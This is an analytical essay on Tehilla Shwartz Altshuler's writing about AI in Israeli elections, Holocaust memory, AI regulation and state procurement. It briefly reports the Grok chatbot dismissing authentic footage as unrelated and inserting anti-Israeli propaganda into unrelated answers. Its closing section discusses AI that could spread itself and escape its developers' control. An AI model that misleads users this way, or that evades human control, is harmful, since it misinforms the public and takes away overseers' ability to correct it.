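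Shwartz Altshuler's foreign examples are weaker than she suggests. She cited the phone call in which a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. Thousands of voters in New Hampshire received it, but nobody knows how many stayed home because of it, as Blizovsky (2026) notes in *Not Only Deepfakes*, an article on the Hebrew science site Hayadan. She also mentioned a fake video of an Irish "cabinet minister" withdrawing from an election. The video showed Catherine Connolly, a presidential candidate who had never been a minister and who won by a landslide.

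Blizovsky suggests asking four separate questions: whether the technology can do something, whether anyone has used it that way, whether a coordinated group spread the result, and whether it changed how people voted. The ISNAD case shows coordinated spreading but not an effect on how people voted. Hardly any published case shows such an effect.

### What AI did in the Israeli campaign

Much more is known about how politicians used AI. "This is AI", a project at Israel's Open University, monitored parties' and politicians' accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Its researchers looked first for a disclosure by the author, a label from the platform or a watermark. If they found none, they ran detection software and had people review the findings. Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting* reports the early finding that 1,097 of 8,611 posts since 28 July, or 12.7 percent, had some AI component.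 Likud, Netanyahu's party, had published 70 percent of the AI posts, partly because its candidates were campaigning cheaply in a primary.

By election day the researchers had analysed more than 50,000 posts, and the share that used AI had reached almost 15 percent. Kennedy (2026), in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, wrongly called these posts "deepfakes". The researchers count any use of AI, including a generated background or graphic in an otherwise authentic video. One of Netanyahu's posts, for instance, added threatening AI graphics to a real interview with a man from Gaza.

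Many of the invented scenes were also obviously fake. One popular post showed the opposition politician Gadi Eisenkot in the video game Grand Theft Auto, stealing votes from the right and delivering them to Arab politicians. A disinformation researcher told Kennedy that AI posts in October got nearly three times as many likes as other posts. Popular AI posts may help a campaign without deceiving anyone, although likes don't show that a post won votes.

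In one serious case of deception, FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, found more than 100 fake Instagram profiles, some with AI-generated pictures, that posed as Israelis, attacked the far-right finance minister Bezalel Smotrich and praised his rival Itamar Ben Gvir. The accounts had links to people in Ben Gvir's campaign, but Blizovsky points out that this doesn't prove who ordered or paid for them. Shwartz Altshuler had described this kind of hidden coordination in ISNAD, but here the purpose was apparently domestic.

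On election day Netanyahu shared a report from Channel 14, a broadcaster that supports him, about unusual crowds at Arab polling stations. The picture seemed to show a mass of voters in the town of Sakhnin, but FakeReporter found that it was AI-generated. The post drew more than 2 million views, according to Ynet's Hebrew report, which also described FakeReporter's finding (Kahan, 2026). Netanyahu also shared a claim that someone was spoiling right-wing parties' ballot slips, but the Elections Committee found no evidence of systematic spoiling. Afterwards government supporters, including Netanyahu's son Yair, claimed without evidence that turnout in Arab towns was implausibly high.

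Shwartz Altshuler was right that politicians would attack turnout and trust in the count, and that parties would find AI too useful to fight. But AI was only part of the deception. The evidence for the spoiled ballots was a photograph of a crumpled slip. A Telegram channel with 123,000 followers reported that an Arab party was handing out 8 million shekels in cash from a truck, a story that required only text. Simon and his co-authors would have expected this. Nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed.

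### The Bennett and Lapid image

The sharpest dispute over synthetic images had started nine months earlier. On 22 January 2026, Likud's official X account posted a picture of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, Netanyahu's main rivals at the time, hand in hand with the leaders of Israel's Arab parties. The caption was "Coalition of the Servants", The Jewish Chronicle reported. The Arab leaders had met that day, but without Bennett and Lapid.

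Shwartz Altshuler responded in The Times of Israel with *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*. She called the picture "slopaganda", realistic AI propaganda that campaigns produce in bulk. She doubted that the Knesset would pass a labelling law in time, and thought a general "made with AI" label would not tell voters whether the people or only the background were fake. Calcalist later raised the same problem with mixed content. She proposed a complete ban on AI-generated election propaganda that portrays political rivals, based on Section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law, which forbids unfair interference with another party's campaign.

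Bennett petitioned the Elections Committee, and its chair, Justice Noam Sohlberg, ordered Likud to take the picture down. He relied on Section 13, as Shwartz Altshuler had urged, but for a different reason. According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, by the law firm S. Horowitz, Sohlberg noted that nobody had proved the picture was AI-generated and that it might have been made with ordinary editing software. He ruled against Likud because the picture looked authentic and could mislead voters, though a clear label might have made it permissible. He wrote that political speech does not include a freedom to "fabricate reality".

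Sohlberg's test is better than Shwartz Altshuler's ban. Under her rule, Bennett would have had to prove which software Likud used, and a forger who used Photoshop would have escaped. The ban would also have covered much legitimate mockery. The Forward reported that Netanyahu posted an AI video in which Bennett and Lapid peel off their faces to reveal two Arab politicians. It is crude and plays on hostility to Arab citizens, but no viewer could take it for a recording. A newspaper cartoonist could legally draw the same scene. In 2016 Shwartz Altshuler opposed the Facebook Bill because it reached far beyond the danger meant to justify it, and her own proposal has the same fault.

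She could reply that a simple ban works faster. She writes that the picture reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes, whereas a judge needs time to decide whether voters would be fooled. Sohlberg refused to order a correction partly because Bennett had waited a week to petition, and he feared that a correction would only renew attention to the picture. The Elections Committee also told Kennedy that fakes can leave a lasting impression even when labelled. These are good arguments for quick hearings and substantial penalties. Likud had to pay only 8,500 shekels in costs, according to Israel National News.

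Netanyahu also posted an AI video in which Eisenkot runs towards a young man, then turns away to embrace the Arab politician Mansour Abbas. Ynetnews reported in *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* that many viewers thought the young man resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who died fighting in Gaza. Shwartz Altshuler's ban would have stopped this video. But the offence lay in the cruelty of using a dead soldier to attack his father, which a campaign could also do with an actor.

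Sohlberg had left labelling to the legislature in the Bennett case, but he changed course that summer. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* reported that from 26 July campaigns had to label material they had made with AI or substantially altered in a way that could mislead the public. The same day, *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) on Israel National News reported that he had ordered Smotrich to delete an AI video about Eisenkot for misleading voters. Shwartz Altshuler had been right that the committee could act without the Knesset. However, her ban would not have covered the Sakhnin picture, which showed ordinary voters and no political rival.

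### Falsified history

From 2025 Shwartz Altshuler applied the same worry about evidence to Jewish history. In her op-ed on Jews as a "canary", she wrote that AI systems were gaining the ability to erase the Holocaust from historical narratives or rewrite the founding of Israel, but she gave no example of either.

In December 2025, attackers targeted a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. In *The Bondi Attack and the Cognitive Fog of Online Antisemitism*, for The Jerusalem Post, Shwartz Altshuler reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, misidentified the civilian who disarmed an attacker and described authentic footage as an unrelated viral clip. She also reported that it inserted anti-Israeli propaganda into answers to questions that had nothing to do with Israel. She called the result "cognitive fog", because people could not establish basic facts when they most needed them. She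 asked governments to require transparency about how platforms amplify information and target users, and about when content is machine-made.

Grok's errors are a good argument for such rules, and a chatbot that rejects genuine footage may do more harm than another fake. Shwartz Altshuler also made the broader claim that Iran, Qatar and others use attacks like the one at Bondi in coordinated influence operations. She offered no evidence that they had done so in that case, and Grok could have made all these mistakes without any government's involvement.

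On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2026, Shwartz Altshuler wrote about her grandmother, Irene Riemstein, in *Our Memories of the Holocaust Risk Being Rewritten*. Irene was sent alone to Budapest at thirteen, survived Auschwitz and died in 2021. AI can now animate her few photographs, imitate her voice and fill the gaps in her story, but it can also invent a life for her in which the Holocaust never happened. Shwartz Altshuler wrote that if people can no longer tell testimony from fabrication, "Never forget" will become "Never know". She told Ynet in *When the last survivor is gone, can AI be trusted* that she was making a video with both versions of Irene's life. She expected the false one to attract far more attention online.

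This is the most moving of her articles, but it overstates how much depends on appearances. She wrote that there is "no clear criterion for what counts as testimony". Archivists do have one, because they record who gave an account, when, to whom, and where the recording has been since. Tens of thousands of survivors recorded interviews before generative AI existed, and historians can check them against deportation lists, trial records and the camps. A convincing video of Irene growing old in Slovakia would not alter that evidence.

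It could still mislead a teenager who never looks at an archive, so Shwartz Altshuler's demand for clear labels makes sense. That demand should also cover the true half of her video. She has published a picture of Irene in Auschwitz, captioned as AI-generated. If someone reposts it without the caption, a Holocaust denier will be able to say correctly that this photograph of Auschwitz is fake.

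## Regulating AI and its use by the state

Justice Sohlberg had to rule on AI pictures under an election law written long before such pictures existed. He had no general AI law to apply, because in 2023 the Israeli government chose soft law instead, meaning ethical principles and guidelines that no court or agency can enforce. Shwartz Altshuler had opposed this approach since the first draft, and much of her longer work on AI is about what should replace it.

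### The government's policy and the case for a law

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published the draft on 30 October 2022. In a covering letter, the minister described it as the first set of government principles on AI that Israel had put out for public comment. The final version followed in December 2023, and the ministry gave its reasons in an English summary, *Responsible Innovation* (2023). It argued that contract, tort, consumer and privacy law already dealt with some of the dangers. It also thought that regulators, such as those for banks or medical devices, knew their own fields, so each should decide whether its sector needed AI rules, with a new coordination centre to keep them consistent. The ministry preferred voluntary standards and self-regulation so that rules could develop gradually with the technology. It also worried about cost, since a broad duty to explain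 AI decisions, for example, could be expensive, technically difficult and a threat to trade secrets. It left room for a general law later.

High-tech companies produce 18 percent of Israel's GDP, nearly twice their share in the United States, according to *Proactive caution*, an article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

On 24 December 2022, Shwartz Altshuler, Amir Cahane, Gadi Perl and Ori Freiman responded to the draft with an opinion. They welcomed the government's work but said voluntary principles could be a "fig leaf", a way to admit a problem without giving anyone the power to deal with it. They argued that companies will readily follow a principle such as reliability, because customers want reliable products, but that a credit-rating company whose software nobody else can inspect may profit from discrimination. They also cited facial recognition. Several large companies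 had stopped or limited sales to the police in 2020, but Clearview AI continued, and by 2021 police in at least 24 countries had used its software.

They also found a flaw in the government's plan. The ministry wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches, but a company has little reason to enter one if there are no binding rules to relax.

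The four wanted Israel to adopt at least the bans in the EU's draft AI law, including those on social scoring by public authorities and on live biometric identification by police. Other bans could be temporary, for technologies that scientists do not yet trust, such as emotion recognition. They warned that without such limits Israel could become the world's "back yard", where companies develop and test what other countries forbid.

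They proposed combining a general law with rules for particular sectors. The general law could require chatbots to identify themselves and require disclosure of AI-made text, images and video, though by 2026 Shwartz Altshuler was more doubtful about general labels. Most of their examples of sector rules came from the workplace. New York City requires independent bias audits of software that helps employers choose staff, and Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews. These rules cover hiring and would not settle who controls a digital copy of a worker, a question Shwartz Altshuler discussed on a Globes podcast in November 2026.

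The four responded to the objection that binding rules slow innovation. They argued that with clear rules a startup knows what it may build, and that exporters have to meet foreign standards anyway. They added that innovation that depends on low standards may not be worth having. This answer is reasonable for an established exporter, but a startup testing its first product at home would have to pay for compliance before it had any customers.

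To support the "back yard" argument, they cited a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran, which linked new privacy laws in the EU and California to clinical trials moving to countries with weaker protection. That is a good reason not to be the country with the weakest law, but it also suggests that strict laws drive some work away. The case for legislation is therefore strongest where the rules are narrow. A ban on social scoring would prohibit one product that few Israelis would miss, whereas a duty to label all AI-made text would affect almost any company that uses a chatbot.

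The four also objected to leaving the law to a ministry whose job is to promote industry, and wanted the Justice Ministry to lead. The English abstract of *Human, Machine, State*, her 2023 book with Cahane, puts the AI regulator inside Israel's Regulatory Authority, at least for the next few years. This is an odd choice because Israel set up that authority partly to reduce the burden of regulation, so it might share the pro-industry bias the four had complained about.

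The book's main proposal is that the regulator would assess each system twice, first for how dangerous it could be as designed, and then for how well its results match its task, in case it causes harm outside the role its designers intended. Because a general law would take time, the book also calls for regulators to update existing statutes on privacy, copyright, consumer protection, evidence and government procurement.

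### The Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect

In May 2024 the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, published *‘Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect’* (Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler, 2024), which extended this argument to a second country. The report began with two existing models. The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because companies and governments want access to the European market. Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler used the term Washington Effect for the spread of the American preference for light regulation, which happens because American companies are dominant and other governments want to build companies like them. They wrote that officials in India and Israel discuss following Europe while local companies press them not to, and both countries end up with voluntary ethics.

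The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, decide who gets welfare or help the police. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl (2024) summarised these duties in *A Guide for the Adoption of New Technologies by Local Government*. A provider must manage risks, check its data for bias, keep records and allow a person to intervene or stop the system. It must also pass an assessment before selling the system and monitor it afterwards.

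Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler wanted something between this and the American approach, which they called the Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect. They based it on five imperatives:

- **Democratic stability.** AI-driven disinformation could exploit the social divisions in both countries. It could also cause a bank run or a market crash, for instance through a false report of a terrorist attack.
- **National security.** Both states should use AI for defence, with safeguards against escalation and international partnerships to prevent an arms race.
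- **Shared economic gain.** Regulators should tie AI policy to competition law and watch for buyers who acquire local startups in a way that suppresses competition.
- **Language.** Foreign models may work badly in Hebrew and in India's many languages, so policy should support better models and better content moderation.
- **Local interests.** Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon prefer the same rules everywhere, so governments should not let them set policy.

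To put this into practice, they proposed combining ethical principles with binding law and giving companies incentives to follow international technical standards, such as those of NIST, the American standards institute. They also suggested "selective beta testing" and "limited liability" for the companies that make and market AI.

The name is misleading, because the Brussels Effect depends on companies having to obey the EU or lose their European customers, and Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler describe no such mechanism for Mumbai and Tel Aviv. They concede that India and Israel have relatively little urgency or ability to set standards for the technology giants. They propose a national policy that other countries might imitate. In the conclusion, which the Israel Democracy Institute also published, they hope it will appeal to countries in the Global South that might otherwise follow China or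 Russia.

The report's argument also depends on India and Israel being more alike than they are. Both are democracies with serious security threats, many engineers and weak technology policy. But India has a huge consumer market, so a company might accept demanding rules to stay there. Israel has only about ten million people, so a company could more easily delay a product there or leave out Hebrew. The advice on acquisitions would also affect the two countries differently. Many Israeli founders and investors make their money by selling to a large foreign company, as Mobileye's did in 2017, and a regulator who blocked such sales could cut off funding for new startups.

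The comparison is better on language, but Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler mention only Hebrew on the Israeli side. Arabic is the first language of about a fifth of Israelis, and Meta's moderation had already gone wrong in both languages. The government's own AI programme, however, covered language technology in Hebrew and Arabic, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel’s New AI Policy*.

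The proposal is least specific about its most important parts. Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler do not say which products need testing, who would test them or what counts as a pass. "Limited liability" could mean a cap on damages or liability for only some kinds of harm, and these would affect a company very differently.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told significant platforms to get government permission before releasing "untested" AI. Companies and lawyers protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In their account of the episode, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler concluded that governments should consult more before publishing rules. That is sensible, but compulsory beta testing, like India's rule, would raise the question of who decides when a product is ready.

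They were also a little unfair to Israel's 2023 policy when they wrote that it "does not call for regulatory intervention", because the ministry had told each regulator to examine its sector and regulate where necessary. The better criticism is that the policy set no deadlines for doing this.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and its bans took effect six months later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to make compliance easier. The same month, India issued AI governance guidelines that relied on existing laws instead of a new AI statute. Israel strengthened its privacy law in August 2024, and in 2026 Sohlberg required labels on misleading AI campaign material. Both steps fit Shwartz Altshuler's advice to update existing law, and they are close to the government's stated plan to deal with AI one field at a time.

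### The state as a user of AI

The 2023 policy applied only to private companies, and the ministry said that a policy for the government's own systems would follow. Shwartz Altshuler and her co-authors had already objected to this gap in the draft. Public authorities were using learning systems that could affect welfare, tax and policing, and the state's purchases also influence what companies develop.

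Her guide with Perl, published in July 2024, is about such purchases. Despite its English title, it covers national bodies as well as local ones. They examined three failures:

- A school district in Houston, Texas, bought software that rated teachers by their pupils' progress, and the teachers' union said the district dismissed people on the basis of its scores. The formula was a trade secret. The court objected that teachers could not check or challenge their scores, but it also held that a government may use "blunt tools".
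- Israeli police used Pegasus, NSO's spyware, to investigate suspects.
- At Ben Gurion Airport, an AI system picked out suspected drug smugglers for body searches, and the officers who used it did not know how it worked.

In January 2022 the newspaper Calcalist reported that police had used Pegasus spyware to hack Israelis' phones without court orders. The police at first denied using the system, but it later emerged that they had. The attorney general froze its use and appointed a team led by his deputy, Amit Merari. According to Shwartz Altshuler and Perl, the team found no sign that police had infected phones without an order, but it did find that they had introduced the spyware through a closed internal process, with incomplete legal advice and without clear procedures or adequate records. The guide also counts breaches of Israel's wiretapping law among the harms in its Israeli cases.

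Shwartz Altshuler and Perl think officials made the same mistake in all three cases by treating a new power as a better version of an old tool. To prevent this, they proposed a "risk and disruption" questionnaire for any body that wants to buy new technology. It asks whether the product gives the state a power it lacked, whether it changes who makes a decision, which rights and groups it affects, whether anyone can explain and contest its results, and what happened when others used it. If the answers cause concern, the buyer would have to convene a forum with outside experts and bodies such as the privacy and cyber authorities. A second check would follow before full use, and another about a year later. In December 2024 Shwartz Altshuler released a questionnaire for download on the IDI's site, with links to the guide and the 2023 book.

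This is Shwartz Altshuler's most practical work on AI, because officials could use it without waiting for the Knesset to legislate. Its first question would probably have flagged Pegasus, which let police search phones remotely in a way they never could before.

One weakness in the safeguards is that the buyer's own legal advisers decide whether to convene the forum. In the Pegasus case, the police's legal advisers did not have the full facts. The Justice Ministry would get a copy of the questionnaire, but perhaps too late to review the purchase beforehand. The forum also has no veto, so a police force could buy the product over its objections as long as it explained in writing why it disagreed. An outside body should have to approve spyware purchases.

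Shwartz Altshuler and Perl admit that three checks could create bureaucracy, and they want strict deadlines. They argue that stopping a system after the state has paid for it costs more. When the attorney general froze Pegasus, law enforcement officials complained that they could no longer respond to some threats. The argument is convincing for intrusive tools, but a town should be able to finish the form in an afternoon if it wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection.

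Her position on facial recognition is harder to follow. In 2022 she and her co-authors wanted Israel to copy the EU's proposed ban on live identification by police. In the May 2024 report, she and Luthra cited the same issue as an example of a European worry that "may not translate directly to other regions". Two months later, she and Perl presented the introduction of facial recognition in the Netherlands as their one success story. She could consistently oppose live scanning of crowds and accept a carefully supervised search of a police database, but she would have to explain why live scanning is not a pressing issue in Israel. The guide also describes the EU's ban as sweeping, but the final law lets police use live recognition in some cases, such as to find a missing person or respond to an imminent terrorist threat.

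National security is the largest gap in her proposals. The 2022 opinion allowed security agencies exceptions to the bans if the use was necessary and proportionate, but it did not say who would decide whether an exception was justified. It noted that Israel had used counter-terrorism surveillance for civilian purposes during the pandemic, and warned that officials might label other civilian problems as security matters. The use of Pegasus had similarly spread from intelligence agencies to ordinary policing.

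The 2024 report's section on security is even vaguer. It mentions autonomous weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't specify who should approve a target or how anyone outside the army could find out what a system had done. The EU's AI Act offers little to copy here because it exempts military and national security uses.

Official scrutiny has grown, at least for civilian bodies. In June 2026 Israel's State Comptroller published a survey of 70 public bodies, including ministries, hospitals and large cities. He wrote that AI in public services requires transparency, fairness and human control, which is close to what Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues had asked for in 2022.

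### Loss of human control

In 2017 Shwartz Altshuler treated talk of robots taking over as an irrational fear, but by 2024 she took a version of it seriously. She and Luthra included in their list of risks that AI could "autonomously expand and distribute itself", and that competition between countries and companies could lead people to give up control of AI systems, especially if profit came before safety. She returned to the danger in a September 2026 article on the AI race, which responded to an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

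The 2024 proposal does little about this risk. Its central idea is that the dangers of AI differ from country to country, so each should write rules for its own languages, institutions and enemies. That makes sense for election propaganda, but much less for a system that escapes its developer's control, which could harm Israelis whatever the Knesset had decided. Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler also expect both countries to depend on models from abroad. Their regulators could test a finished product but would have little say over how a company trained it or what the company kept inside its laboratories.

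Limited liability would not help much either. If it means a cap on damages, it protects a company most when the harm is greatest, so it gives the weakest incentive to prevent a catastrophe. The more relevant parts of her work are the international partnerships in the 2024 report and the second test in the 2023 book, which is whether a system might cause harm outside its intended role. However, the partnerships are meant to prevent a military arms race, and the report does not extend them to the commercial race to which it attributes the loss of control.
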